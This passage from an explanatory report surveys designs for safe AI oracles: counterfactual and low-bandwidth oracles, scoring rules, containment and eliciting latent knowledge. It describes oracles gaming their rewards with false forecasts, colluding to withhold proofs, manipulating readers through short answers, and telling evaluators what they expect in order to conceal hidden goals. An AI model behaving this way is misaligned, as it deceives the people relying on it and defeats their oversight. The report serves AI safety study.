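S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o),

where g′(o) is the slope of the curve at o. The expected score is the height, at m, of the straight line that touches the curve at o. Such a line lies below the curve except where it touches, so the oracle gets the highest expected score by choosing o = m.

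The design is meant to remove the incentive for manipulation. An answer that persuaded its readers to give the oracle more freedom would earn nothing, because the oracle has already received a reward of zero by the time anyone reads its answer. The design assumes that the oracle optimizes only for this reward and cannot tamper with the automatic scoring.

### What the counterfactual oracle requires of a question

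The scoring system must mark the answer without human judgement, so the questioner has to specify the question fully in advance. "What profit will this company report next year?" is suitable if a program can read the published accounts. "Which of these research projects should be funded?" is unsuitable unless somebody first decides how to measure a project's success.

The outcome must also become known when the oracle's answer is erased. If a hospital asks whether a new treatment will work, it must test the treatment even when it never sees the answer. Otherwise the system has no outcome to score the answer against, and the oracle has no incentive to give good answers when the hospital does see them.

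After an oracle's answer is erased, the questioner must not ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicts that this will happen, its answer will describe a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, and the question becomes performative again. Rubi and Johannes think operators would find this rule hard to follow, because they want answers to all their questions and may ask again in different words.

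It may not be enough for one group of operators to follow the rule. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices in a world where nobody reads its answer but people read the other oracle's. The two predictions depend on each other, and they settle only on an answer that would also be self-consistent for an ordinary oracle.

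The design also makes learning slow. At an erasure rate of 1%, only one question in a hundred yields feedback. There is a 37% chance that the first hundred questions yield none, and collecting 500 scored answers would take about 50,000 questions. If the questions are about next year's profits, each score also takes a year to arrive. A higher erasure rate would produce feedback more often, but the questioner would see fewer of the answers.

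### An experiment with 26 fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Given one of 26 fictional companies, the network forecast that company's profit. If the forecast was erased, the first company's profit was 25, the second's 24, and so on down to 0 for the last. If people read the forecast, the company's profit was 70% of this baseline plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from cases where the forecast was erased.

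The mean squared error on the forecasts that nobody read went to zero as the number of erasures grew. The error on the forecasts that people read did not, because the network was predicting what would have happened if nobody had read them.

Take the company with a baseline profit of 6. A fully trained oracle announces 6, investors and customers respond, and the profit is

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

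For the first company, the oracle announces a forecast of 25, and the actual profit is 32.5. If people asked about every company equally often, a perfectly trained oracle would still have a mean squared error of about 19 on the forecasts they read.

For the company with a baseline of 6, the self-consistent announcement x satisfies x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, so x = 10.5. A reader who knows the profit rule might correct the oracle's 6 to 7.8. But if everybody acted on 7.8 instead, the profit would be 8.88. Repeated corrections would raise the figure towards 10.5.

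The experiment illustrates the design but hardly tests its safety, because the profit rule is invented and the network is too small to manipulate anyone. The results do show that the counterfactual oracle is accurate about a world in which nobody reads its answer. That is enough for a small investor who reads the forecast in private and has little effect on the company, but a public forecast can badly mislead its readers. For designs in which people always read the answer, such as the low-bandwidth oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it.

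### Answering with a set of values

Heitzig argues that counterfactual questions are often about the wrong world. Suppose the founder of a new company asks how likely it is to succeed, "assuming I never read this answer". She knows she will read it, so if the company's success depends on what she and her investors believe, the answer describes a situation they will never be in. Heitzig also thinks removing the oracle's influence is a mistake, because people consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do. He would rather remove its freedom to choose among self-consistent answers.

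In his example, announcing a 0.1 chance of success makes the chance 0.1, because investors lose interest. Announcing 0.9 makes it 0.9. Announcing 0.8 would also make itself true, but that figure is unstable. If people keep revising their estimate to account for its effects, it drifts down towards 0.1 when it starts slightly below 0.8 and up towards 0.9 when it starts slightly above. An oracle that picks one of these numbers is making a decision about the company that the founder never asked it to make.

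Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values instead. His calculation for the founder makes four assumptions.

- If the oracle gives no answer, the chance of success is 0.4.
- If it announces a single number, a higher number leads to a higher chance, and only 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are self-consistent.
- If it announces several numbers, people respond to the midpoint of the range, but the uncertainty pulls the result back towards 0.4. The wider the range, the stronger the pull.
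- The oracle knows how people would react to every possible answer, including the ones it never gives.

Requiring only that the resulting chance lie in the announced set would not be enough. The set containing only 0.1 would pass, and so would the set containing only 0.9, so the oracle would have the same choice as before. The whole range from 0 to 1 would always pass but would give the founder no information.

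Heitzig therefore allows readers to narrow the set to any part of it and act as though the oracle had announced only that part. Whatever they do, the resulting chance must be in the set. Every value in the set must also result from some such narrowing. In symbols, if f(C′) is the chance that results from announcing C′, the set C must satisfy

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a part of C}.

The oracle must report the smallest set that meets this condition. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set exists, so the oracle cannot choose between different answers.

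The oracle can build the set step by step. Giving no answer, which counts as announcing the empty set, leads to 0.4, so the set must include 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would lead to about 0.31, so the set must include that value too. The oracle then works out the reactions to 0.31 alone and to both numbers together, adds those, and continues. In the founder's case, the result contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some scattered points up to 0.40. It includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the process starts at 0.4 and never gets past the unstable value at 0.8.

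A founder given this answer would not learn that her company could have a 90% chance if people believed in it. Heitzig also offers a version that must include every self-consistent number, which here gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90. This range treats the hopeful and gloomy outcomes alike, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to invest. He leaves open which version is better.

The answer is simpler if the oracle may report only an unbroken range. Suppose that higher announcements never lower the result, that small changes in the announcement have small effects, and that any result of announcing a range could also come from announcing a single value in it. The smallest range then runs from the result of giving no answer to the self-consistent value reached from there by repeated correction. For the fictional company with a baseline of 6, this range is 6 to 10.5, which includes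 the 7.8 that results from announcing 6. The founder's case breaks the last condition, because uncertainty alone moves the result towards 0.4.

The fourth assumption is the hardest to satisfy. The oracle can give only one answer to each question, so nobody ever observes the reactions that the other answers would have caused. Heitzig acknowledges that how to estimate these reactions is an open question. If the oracle estimates them incorrectly, it can follow his rule exactly and still report the wrong set.

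### Choosing the answer by an audited rule

The Scientist AI, as described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), divides the handling of performative questions between two parts. The Predictor estimates probabilities, and the Scaffold, which is ordinary code around the Predictor, decides what to release.

The Predictor treats the announced answer as an intervention. It estimates what would happen if somebody set the answer to 0.9, without treating the 0.9 as evidence about the company. An oracle that produces 0.9 itself has presumably received good sales figures, and those figures would make success more likely even if nobody read the announcement. Each possible announcement then has one definite predicted result. The actual outcome never feeds back into the Predictor's current training, so training does not reward it for steering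 events.

If several announcements are self-consistent, the Scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. If none are, it can choose the one closest to self-consistent. According to Heitzig, one suggested rule is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm. In the founder's case, the Scaffold would compare the consequences of announcing 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and an auditor could see why it chose the one it did.

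Rubi and Johannes had earlier warned against having an oracle choose the answer that is better for humanity, because someone would then have to give the oracle the right goals, a problem oracles were supposed to avoid. A written rule makes the choice visible, which is better than leaving it to whatever the oracle learned in training. Somebody must still decide what counts as harm, and investors who lose money after reading an encouraging forecast may disagree with that decision.

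Heitzig suggests his smallest set as one rule the Scaffold could use, though he notes that the Scaffold is designed to release a single answer. Both proposals depend on accurate predictions of how people would react to announcements that nobody makes.

### Questions about other circumstances

A questioner can also ask what would happen under a stated condition. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes using large language models this way, on the view that they may be predictors of what text would appear in given circumstances. The questioner would ask the model to predict what capable human researchers would write after working on a research problem for some time, instead of asking for the model's own solution.

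The condition can only be something the model might observe, such as a news report that a factory has closed. The questioner cannot make the model assume the closure is real, and the model may treat the report as false. If the condition is strange enough, the model may infer a strange explanation for it.

One way to try to keep an answer from influencing the event it predicts resembles the counterfactual oracle. People commit to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, and the questioner asks the model to predict what will happen if that number comes up. Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about this, because other AI systems might predict the model's output and act on it even if nobody reads it. They are more hopeful about asking the model to predict events in a world with no powerful AI systems.

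- *Conditions that make an AI the likely author.* In 1990, a record of an exceptionally strong chess game would almost certainly have come from human players. By 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a computer. As AI improves, a request for outstanding research may likewise lead the model to predict what an AI would write, possibly one that wants to deceive its readers.

- *Very unlikely conditions.* Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that a hostile AI already exists and would be sure to fake the observation in question. If the observation has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising in the ordinary way, then by Bayes' rule the model should be about 91% confident that the hostile AI produced it. The model's prediction of what comes next would then mostly be a prediction of what that AI would write.

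- *Conditions made from the model's own earlier output.* A questioner might ask for a year of research, assume in the next question that it already exists, and ask for another year. A year of research that appears overnight is less likely than one that takes a year, so each round makes the condition more suspicious.

- *Requests beyond the model's ability.* These make an AI author more likely without producing a better answer.

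Asking only about the past avoids some of these problems, since a prediction cannot influence events that are already over. But the model may know what really happened and treat a question about a different past as fiction. The proposal also assumes the model is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how far this remains true after companies train a model further to be helpful. If it does not, their precautions no longer apply.

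### Comparing possible decisions

Most people who ask an oracle what would happen under different circumstances want to choose between them. A doctor might ask how likely each of two treatments is to cure a patient, and then use the one with the higher forecast. Only the forecast for that treatment is scored, so the oracle can improve its score by giving dishonest forecasts.

Suppose the first treatment has a 60% chance of curing the patient and the second has a 10% chance. If the oracle reports this honestly, the doctor uses the first treatment and the oracle's expected penalty is 0.24. If it claims that the first treatment has only a 5% chance, the doctor uses the second, and the expected penalty is 0.09. The patient gets the worse treatment, and nobody finds out that the forecast for the better one was false.

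*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes asking two or more oracles and rewarding each only for being more accurate than its rivals. With two oracles, one's gain is the other's loss. An oracle then gains nothing by steering the doctor towards the predictable treatment, because its rival can predict that treatment equally well. Lying is also risky. If the rival honestly reports 60% and the doctor tries the first treatment, the oracle that said 5% has an expected penalty of about 0.54, compared with 0.24 for the honest one.

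The paper proves that oracles in such a contest have no incentive to influence which action the questioner takes, and that the questioner can use this to get honest forecasts and choose the best action. It also proves that no other kind of scoring achieves this. In a small artificial environment, models trained this way did not learn to influence outcomes, even where doing so would otherwise have been rewarded. The method also corrected a model that had already learned to influence outcomes, and it worked faster and more fully than just removing the incentive.

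Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this method lets the questioner read every answer, but it needs at least two oracles that really compete. Like any comparison of oracles, it can fail if the oracles share a mistake or a goal. Here the doctor may never discover the failure, because nobody tries a treatment that both oracles underrate.

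## Limiting the length, choice and number of answers

A doctor who has only one oracle can still limit what it may say. A low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a short list that people wrote beforehand and judged harmless. At its shortest, the list contains only "yes" and "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke, who also propose the counterfactual oracle, suggest the low-bandwidth design for cases where somebody always reads the answer.

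For questions with too many possible answers to list, one proposal is to estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and allow only shorter answers. The estimate is the weak point of this proposal, because nobody has experience of what a system far more intelligent than its readers could do with even fifty characters. A careful questioner will therefore set K very low.

### Counting the possible answers

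One way to compare forms of answer is to count the different messages each allows. A bit is a single choice between two possibilities, so b bits can distinguish 2^b messages.

| Form of answer | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One item from a list of ten | 10 | 3.3 |
| A probability in whole per cent | 101 | 6.7 |
| All ten items, ranked | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| A profit from $0 to $1 billion, to the nearest dollar | 1,000,000,001 | 29.9 |
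| 100 characters of text, using 26 letters and spaces | about 10¹⁴³ | about 475 |

An oracle that ranks ten items can send 362,880 times as many different messages as one that only names the best. Questioners can often give up detail they don't need. An investor who wants only a rough idea of next year's profit can ask for it to the nearest $100 million, which leaves 11 possible messages instead of a billion.

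The timing of a reply can also carry information. An oracle that may say "yes" or "no" at any second within ten minutes can send 1,200 different messages. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a forum essay about getting useful work from a hostile AI, proposes putting a program between the oracle and its reader. The program always delivers the answer after exactly ten minutes.

### Why the reward must cover one question only

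The list limits each answer separately. An oracle that maximises its total reward can still give a wrong answer now to earn more later. Suppose each right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer today raises the oracle's chance of being right on each of the next 99 questions from 60% to 70%. It loses one point today but can expect to gain 9.9 later, a net gain of 8.9. It might also give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination.

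Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require an *episodic* reward. The oracle receives its whole reward for one question before anybody asks the next, and its objective includes nothing that happens afterwards. A wrong answer would then lower its reward for that question, with no later gain to make up for the loss.

It is not clear that engineers can build an oracle that cares only about the present question. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, a reader asked whether Armstrong was just assuming that the AI would behave well. He replied that the designers give the oracle its reward, so in theory they can make the reward episodic and train the oracle that way. A commenter on Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a post offering prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, objected, much as Rubi and Johannes do, that ordinary training does not distinguish a system that cares only about the present question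 from one that cares about all of them. Another commenter there did not accept that a trained system will avoid manipulation just because manipulation would not raise the reward, and wanted reasons to think that training would find a system with the right property.

### Combining short answers

Suppose experts judge any 5-bit message safe, which allows 2⁵ = 32 answers, but the question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. The questioner might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the other five.

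The reader would then have a 10-bit message, and nobody has judged 10-bit messages safe. The experts examined 32 answers, but those answers form 1,024 possible pairs. Similarly, every drug on a list can be safe alone while two of them together cause internal bleeding. Four 5-bit answers, or twenty yes-or-no answers, have 1,048,576 possible combinations.

Armstrong and O'Rourke allow people to combine answers only if the questioner can verify the first oracle's answer, reward that oracle and shut it down before asking the second oracle.

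For example, an engineer is looking for a fault in a machine with 1,024 parts, arranged in 32 cabinets of 32. The first oracle names a cabinet, and the engineer confirms with a meter that the fault is inside. The second oracle names a part only after this check. By then the first oracle already has its reward, so it gains nothing from the second one's answer.

A safe with a ten-digit binary code does not meet the condition. Nobody can test the first five digits alone, so both oracles must wait for their reward until somebody has tried the whole code. Each might then do better by contributing half of a dangerous message than half of the right code.

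### Questions whose best answer stays the same

Because people read every answer from a low-bandwidth oracle, its questions can be performative, meaning that the answer can affect the outcome being asked about. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers.

Let L be the list of permitted answers, including a blank answer ∅ for saying nothing, and let R(o) be the reward for answer o. The question is top answer preserving if

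argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)).

E is the expected value, and "argmax" on both sides means the answer or answers o′ in L that make it highest. The left side is the answer that would best match events if the oracle stayed silent. The right side is the answer that scores best when the oracle announces it.

Suppose an investor asks an oracle which of three companies' shares will rise most this week. The oracle's reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), where n is the number of companies and r is the rank of the company it names, so the reward is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 0 for third. Without an announcement, the shares of companies A, B and C would rise by 12%, 5% and 4%.

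If the investor buys a few shares after reading the answer, the named company might gain 3 more percentage points. If the oracle names A, A rises by 15% and comes first. If it names B, B rises by only 8%, still behind A's 12%. A is the best answer either way, so the question is top answer preserving.

If a television programme broadcasts the answer, the named company might gain an extra 10 percentage points. If named, B would rise by 15% and C by 14%, and either would beat A's 12%. All three answers would earn the full reward, so the question is not top answer preserving. The oracle decides which company wins, and the reward gives it no reason to prefer A.

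Whether a question is suitable can therefore depend on its audience as well as its wording. To judge this, the questioner has to estimate how people would react to answers the oracle never gives. The same difficulty arises with Heitzig's sets of values.

### Funding the oracle's choice and a random one

A questioner does not always have to define success in advance. According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what people want from the list and the way they hand out rewards. People could then ask questions where they can recognise a good result but cannot describe it beforehand.

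Their example is a funder choosing among research projects. Funding only the project the oracle chooses would leave no others to compare it with, so they suggest the following procedure.

1. The oracle names a project from the list.
2. The funder pays for that project and for another one picked at random.
3. After a fixed period, judges score both.
4. The oracle's reward is the score of its own choice minus the score of the random one.

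Suppose four projects would earn scores of 9, 6, 4 and 1. If the oracle names the best, the random project comes from the other three, whose average is 11/3, so the expected reward is 9 − 11/3, or about 5.3. Naming the second-best project brings 6 − 14/3, or about 1.3, and the other two bring a loss. In general, if the scores of n projects add up to S, naming a project with score v brings an expected reward of

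v − (S − v)/(n − 1) = (nv − S)/(n − 1).

This rises with v, so the oracle does best by naming the project with the highest expected score.

In Armstrong's version for his contest, the oracle gets a reward if the judges prefer its choice, however narrowly. Rewarding a win instead of the difference in scores can change the answer. Suppose one project is certain to score 5, another has a 10% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 0, and the random project scores 4. A reward for winning favours the certain project, which always wins, over the risky one, which wins one time in ten. A reward for the difference favours the risky project, because its expected lead is 6 points and the certain project's is 1. The funder has to decide which kind of project it wants before choosing the rule.

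Either rule measures how well a project pleased the judges by a certain date. The oracle gets no reward for a discovery that becomes important ten years later and no penalty for harm that the judges overlook. One comparison proves little about the oracle's skill, because a random choice would win about half the time. The judges may favour a project because they know the oracle picked it, and good researchers may join it for the same reason.

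One contest entry tries to remove this last source of bias. The oracle ranks a million possible experiments, and a program picks three of them at random. Researchers carry out these three without knowing their ranks, and experts then rank the results. The oracle earns a reward only if its order matches the experts' order, which would happen one time in six by chance. Afterwards, the program reveals the oracle's ten highest-ranked experiments in random order.

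The entrant submitted this for a low-bandwidth oracle, but there are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten experiments from a million, so the choice can carry roughly 178 bits. Shuffling the ten removes only the information their order could add, which is less than 22 bits.

### Armstrong's contest

Armstrong offered $350 for the best question for a low-bandwidth oracle, $350 for the best one for a counterfactual oracle, and $300 for other interesting ideas. Entrants had to state how long each episode would last and how to calculate the reward by the end of it. The second requirement ruled out many attractive questions. For example, one entrant wanted to ask why we have found no extraterrestrial civilisations, but no one could score the answer on any reasonable schedule.

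*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* records that two entrants, Wei_Dai and William_S, shared the low-bandwidth prize in June 2020. In William_S's entry, "Plan Criticism", people with a plan for building a safe AI write a list of possible lines of thought about what might be wrong with the plan. The oracle picks one, and the people pick another at random. They spend a fixed time on both and reward the oracle if its choice proves more useful.

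This procedure is the same as the funding one, except that it allocates attention instead of money. It suits a low-bandwidth oracle well, because people do all the thinking and can judge for themselves any flaw they find. They might still miss a fatal flaw if nobody listed the relevant line of thought.

In Wei_Dai's winning idea, "Pre-Crime 2", the oracle is asked where to look for evidence of the most serious crime now in progress or in preparation. It answers with coordinates and a kind of place, such as a basement. The police search there, and they search the suspects more intrusively only if they find enough evidence. The oracle's reward depends on how serious the crime turns out to be.

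The police can check each answer, but they do so by searching a place that the oracle chose. The list would also be too long for anyone to judge each answer harmless. With coordinates accurate to ten metres and twenty kinds of place, it would contain about 10¹⁴ answers, or 47 bits.

Wei_Dai also won the counterfactual prize, for questions that ask what people would have produced if they had done difficult work themselves. One asks for the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum in some future period.

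### Choosing among true answers

Checking that an answer is true does not limit which true answer the oracle gives. Suppose a theorem has a proof with 20 places where either of two steps could come first. There are then 2²⁰, or about a million, valid proofs. A proof checker would accept any of them, so the oracle still has 20 bits of choice.

An oracle has more influence if it can also choose which theorem to prove. A mathematician who asks for "an interesting new result" lets the oracle decide which subject people will work on next. The same problem is more serious when the oracle is asked for a plan. If five designs for a water treatment plant meet every requirement in the question, the oracle can pick the one with a drawback that the requirements do not mention. The data centre manager had this problem when the oracle named the fault whose repair most benefited the oracle itself.

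The questioner can reduce the oracle's choice of answers by fixing a rule in advance, such as asking for the shortest proof and, among equally short ones, the first in alphabetical order. At most one proof fits this description, and *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* describes a way to find it with yes/no questions. Each question goes to a fresh oracle, which must give any proof it finds to a program that tells people only whether a suitable proof arrived. The questioner asks for a proof one symbol long, then two, and so on until an oracle succeeds. The questioner then asks whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and settles the remaining symbols one by one in the same way.

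This takes about two questions per symbol, though the essay describes a faster version that would need about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. The program checks the proof, so an oracle cannot give a false "yes", but it can give a false "no" by withholding a proof. If the oracles share an aim, they could each withhold proofs until the procedure arrives at one that suits them. The essay expresses the hope that a severe enough punishment would prevent this, but a note added after readers objected says that the scheme does not work at all.

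In the discussion of Armstrong's contest, a reader suggested making the oracle prove that its proof is the shortest. A program would check this second proof, and people would never see it. This would remove the need to trust a "no", but it may be impractical, because a negative claim like "no shorter proof exists" may itself have no short proof.

Even a perfect rule for choosing a solution removes only the oracle's influence over which one people get. According to the essay, most solutions to a badly stated problem might be harmful, and then the first one in alphabetical order probably would be too.

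### Yampolskiy's safe questions

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed restricting both the question and the answer. He calls a question safe if a human could find the answer without the AI's help. He would submit only safe questions with two possible answers that seem equally likely, and have a group of experts review each question first.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. She thinks they are equally likely to work and asks the AI which to try first. If she tried the wrong one first, she would still find the cure, but three years later. The AI speeds up the work without changing the result, and he compares it to a very lucky guesser in a multiple-choice test.

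If exactly one of the cures works, a truthful answer saves the scientist a year and a half on average, because she would have picked the right one half the time anyway. The worst false answer delays her no longer than an unlucky guess would. This limits the harm, but it also limits the benefit. With 1,024 possible cures, testing them one by one would take about 1,500 years on average, and a truthful answer would save nearly all of that time. But with that many candidates, she could have found the cure without help only in theory.

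Important questions that meet all of Yampolskiy's conditions are probably rare. Two answers can seem equally likely and still have very different consequences, for instance if both are cures and one has a side effect that appears only after decades. People who have had several good answers may also want to relax the conditions one at a time.

In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy calls secure long-term confinement unlikely and hopes such protocols will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. By 2022, in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he was arguing that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

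### When one bit is enough to do harm

Limiting an oracle's answer to one bit does not help if the person asking already plans to take drastic action based on it. Suppose a government asks whether to release a microbe that breaks down plastic in the sea, and the oracle may answer only "yes" or "no". Neither word can harm anyone who reads it, but if the microbe would also destroy marine life, acting on a false "yes" would be a catastrophe.

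A short list of N answers helps when Nε is small, where ε is the probability of disaster if the questioner picked an answer at random and acted on it. Since ε is the average over all N answers, none of them can carry a probability of disaster above Nε. Each extra bit in the answer doubles N, and so doubles this limit. One entry in Armstrong's contest describes a doubling of a probability as one bit of "optimization power".

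If ε is one in a million, a yes/no oracle can raise the risk to at most two in a million. An oracle with 1,024 answers can raise it to about one in a thousand, and with a million answers the limit gives almost no protection. For the microbe, ε is one half, so one bit can make disaster certain. The limit also assumes that people would treat a randomly drawn answer the same way as the oracle's. The limit no longer holds if they skip their own safety tests because an oracle answered "yes".

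The usual reply is to keep the stakes low. Armstrong's sample question for the contest was which of his friends would surprise him most in the next fortnight. He considered the risk small because none of his friends is especially important to the world and the oracle would have only about three bits of influence.

Another reply is that the questioner should list only answers they have already judged harmless. This works for cabinets in a machine, since opening the wrong one does no damage. It is much harder for "Consequentialist", another of Wei_Dai's entries, in which the oracle picks the best of several courses of action written by people. A commenter objected that one of these might allow a hostile AI to take over and give the oracle the highest possible reward, in which case the oracle would recommend it. People could remove that option if they recognised it, but they wanted the oracle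 to judge the consequences of each option for them.

*Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* (Häggström, 2018) examines the most restricted kind of oracle, proposed by Toby Ord. It can only answer "yes" or "no", and its operators reset it after every answer. Häggström concludes that such an AI might in principle still influence the world for its own purposes, but that it is unclear whether it could do so in practice. Much depends on whether it can hide its dishonesty, so a questioner is in a better position if they can check some of the answers later.

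## Relying on answers that nobody can check

A company has trained a new AI system and asks an oracle whether the system has a hidden goal. The oracle answers "no". The company cannot confirm this answer by watching the system behave well, however long it watches. A proof checker cannot confirm it either, because nobody knows how to write "has no hidden goal" as a formal statement.

The oracle may still know the answer, perhaps because it has examined the system's internal workings more thoroughly than any engineer could. But the company can't score the reply, so it can't reward the oracle for honesty on such questions or use them to build a track record.

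### What makes a question latent

A latent question is about something the questioner cannot observe, so whether a question is latent depends on who asks it and what instruments they have. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. By 1846 astronomers had used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out that it existed and roughly where it was. Johann Galle then found it through a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. After that, anyone with a good telescope could check the astronomers' answer.

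In another example, a drone's operator receives the same camera pictures and laser measurements as the drone's software. The laser data are a mass of points that the operator cannot interpret, but the software can use them to work out the shape and distance of each object. Better instruments would not help the operator, who already has all the data.

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the problem in 2021. They wanted a training method that would work however the system organised its knowledge internally.

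Proper scoring rules do not solve the problem, because somebody has to know the outcome to calculate the score. Other methods for getting at private information have a similar limitation. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them, but only because the auctioneer hands over the object to the winner. The company, by contrast, wants an honest answer about the hidden goal when no reward will follow.

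### An oracle that predicts its evaluators

The main example in Friedl and colleagues' paper is an AI weather reporter. It receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and its developers reward it for correctly answering questions about these measurements. They would also like to know whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. Sunshine affects the temperature, so the system may be able to make a good guess. But the developers can't reward it for being right about the sunshine, because they can only compare its answer with their own guess.

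The system's reward is 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. A system that maximizes this reward gives the answer its evaluator would accept, even if its own best guess is different. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an *evaluation simulator*. Christiano and colleagues called it a human simulator, but the evaluator could also be a machine.

Suppose reviewers have labelled 1,000 AI designs as having a hidden goal or not, and 980 of the labels are right. The reviewers missed hidden goals in the other 20 designs because those goals become active only after the usual test period. When oracles are graded against these labels, one that detects and honestly reports every hidden goal scores 980, while one that predicts the reviewers' labels scores 1,000, so training favours the dishonest oracle.

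Friedl and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, meaning that the oracle's best prediction of the verdict sometimes differs from its best guess at the truth. In that case, every oracle that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do less damage. If the 20 wrong labels came from lapses of attention that nobody could predict, the honest oracle and the simulator would both score about 980.

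### Why perfect feedback is not enough

The developers might respond by training only on designs they are sure about. If they remove the 20 doubtful cases and label the rest correctly, both oracles score 980 out of 980. The impossibility theorem deals with this situation under three assumptions.

1. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training.
2. The evaluator would make mistakes under some other conditions.
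3. The training method is indifferent between systems that perform perfectly in training. For all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest oracle.

To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals. One rewards the answer that the available evidence makes most probable, and the other rewards matching the evaluator. The evaluator is always right during training, so a system that perfectly pursues the second goal under all conditions also scores perfectly by the standard of truth. A training method that favors neither goal might therefore select this system. When the company later asks about a design that would fool the reviewers, the system gives the same wrong answer the reviewers would give.

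More training data of the same kind would not change the argument, since the two goals lead to the same answers throughout training. A more capable oracle would not help either, because it would only get better at predicting its evaluators.

Good results on checkable questions are a reason to trust an oracle on similar questions, but they do not show that it will be honest about hidden goals. To trust its answers about those, the questioner needs a separate reason to think that training made the oracle honest.

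### What the theorem does not exclude

The theorem shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. Perhaps training would nearly always produce an honest oracle. It is unclear whether a neural network would more easily learn to turn its beliefs into answers, as an honest oracle must, or to model its evaluators, as a simulator must.

Developers could also look for a training method that rewards a system specifically for reporting what it believes. Friedl and colleagues suggest doing this with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. But researchers have to test any tool for reading beliefs on statements whose truth they know. On those statements, the oracle usually believes the same thing a well-informed person would, so the tool might be detecting either belief.

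With better evaluators, the theorem would matter for fewer questions. It does not cover an evaluator that never errs under any conditions, and a proof checker comes close to being one for formal statements. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they care about.

Experiments on AI systems with deliberately hidden knowledge could help test whether to trust an oracle's answers when nobody can check them. A company might build secret goals into several hundred systems and see whether the oracle finds them. Even a perfect result would apply only to goals like the planted ones, and goals that arise by accident in training may look quite different.

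The theorem makes the simplifying assumption that the oracle and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that "goal" means the same thing to both. An advanced oracle might describe AI designs in its own terms, none of which corresponds to "goal". Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it would then be unclear what counts as an honest answer to the company's question.

### "Someone said X" and "X"

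LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing the Scientist AI. Its designers hope that people will be able to trust the system's Predictor, the part that estimates probabilities, on some latent questions.

Bengio and colleagues think much of the danger in current systems comes from imitation. People write to persuade, please or deceive, and a system that learns to continue their text may pick up these habits along with the facts. The researchers propose rewriting the training data, which they call contextualization. For example, a claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Nearly every statement "X" is rewritten as "someone said X", except for direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements.

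*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a hypothetical case in which somebody floods the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would learn to repeat it. The Predictor should learn more about the people who post it, without necessarily treating their claim as true.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a chemical has a 10% chance of being toxic before anybody reports on it. A careful laboratory reports toxicity for 90% of toxic chemicals and 5% of harmless ones. After such a report, the chance that the chemical is toxic is

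(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67%.

If 10% of chemicals are toxic and a website picks half of all chemicals at random and calls them toxic, each chemical it names still has a 10% chance of being toxic, however often other people copy the claim.

The Predictor should do this for every statement anyone might ask about. Its target is the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where y is the statement in question, x is the context and Dₙ is the dataset of n records. P₀ is the prior, which gives a probability to each possible causal model of the world before any data arrive, with higher probabilities for simpler models. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues want to train a neural network to approximate it.

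Outside mathematics and the sciences, few records would have the plain form "X". The design therefore includes an Explainer, which proposes statements that might account for a record. When the record is that an author wrote X, one of them must be X itself. The Predictor then has to estimate whether X is true as part of explaining why the author wrote it, which gives it practice with plain statements on subjects where nobody has direct measurements.

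A user can thus ask "Is this design safe?" as a separate question from "Would a reviewer say this design is safe?" This works only if the plain question keeps its intended meaning. A Predictor might come to treat "X" as "a careful person would accept X", a reading that would explain many of the same records as the intended one.

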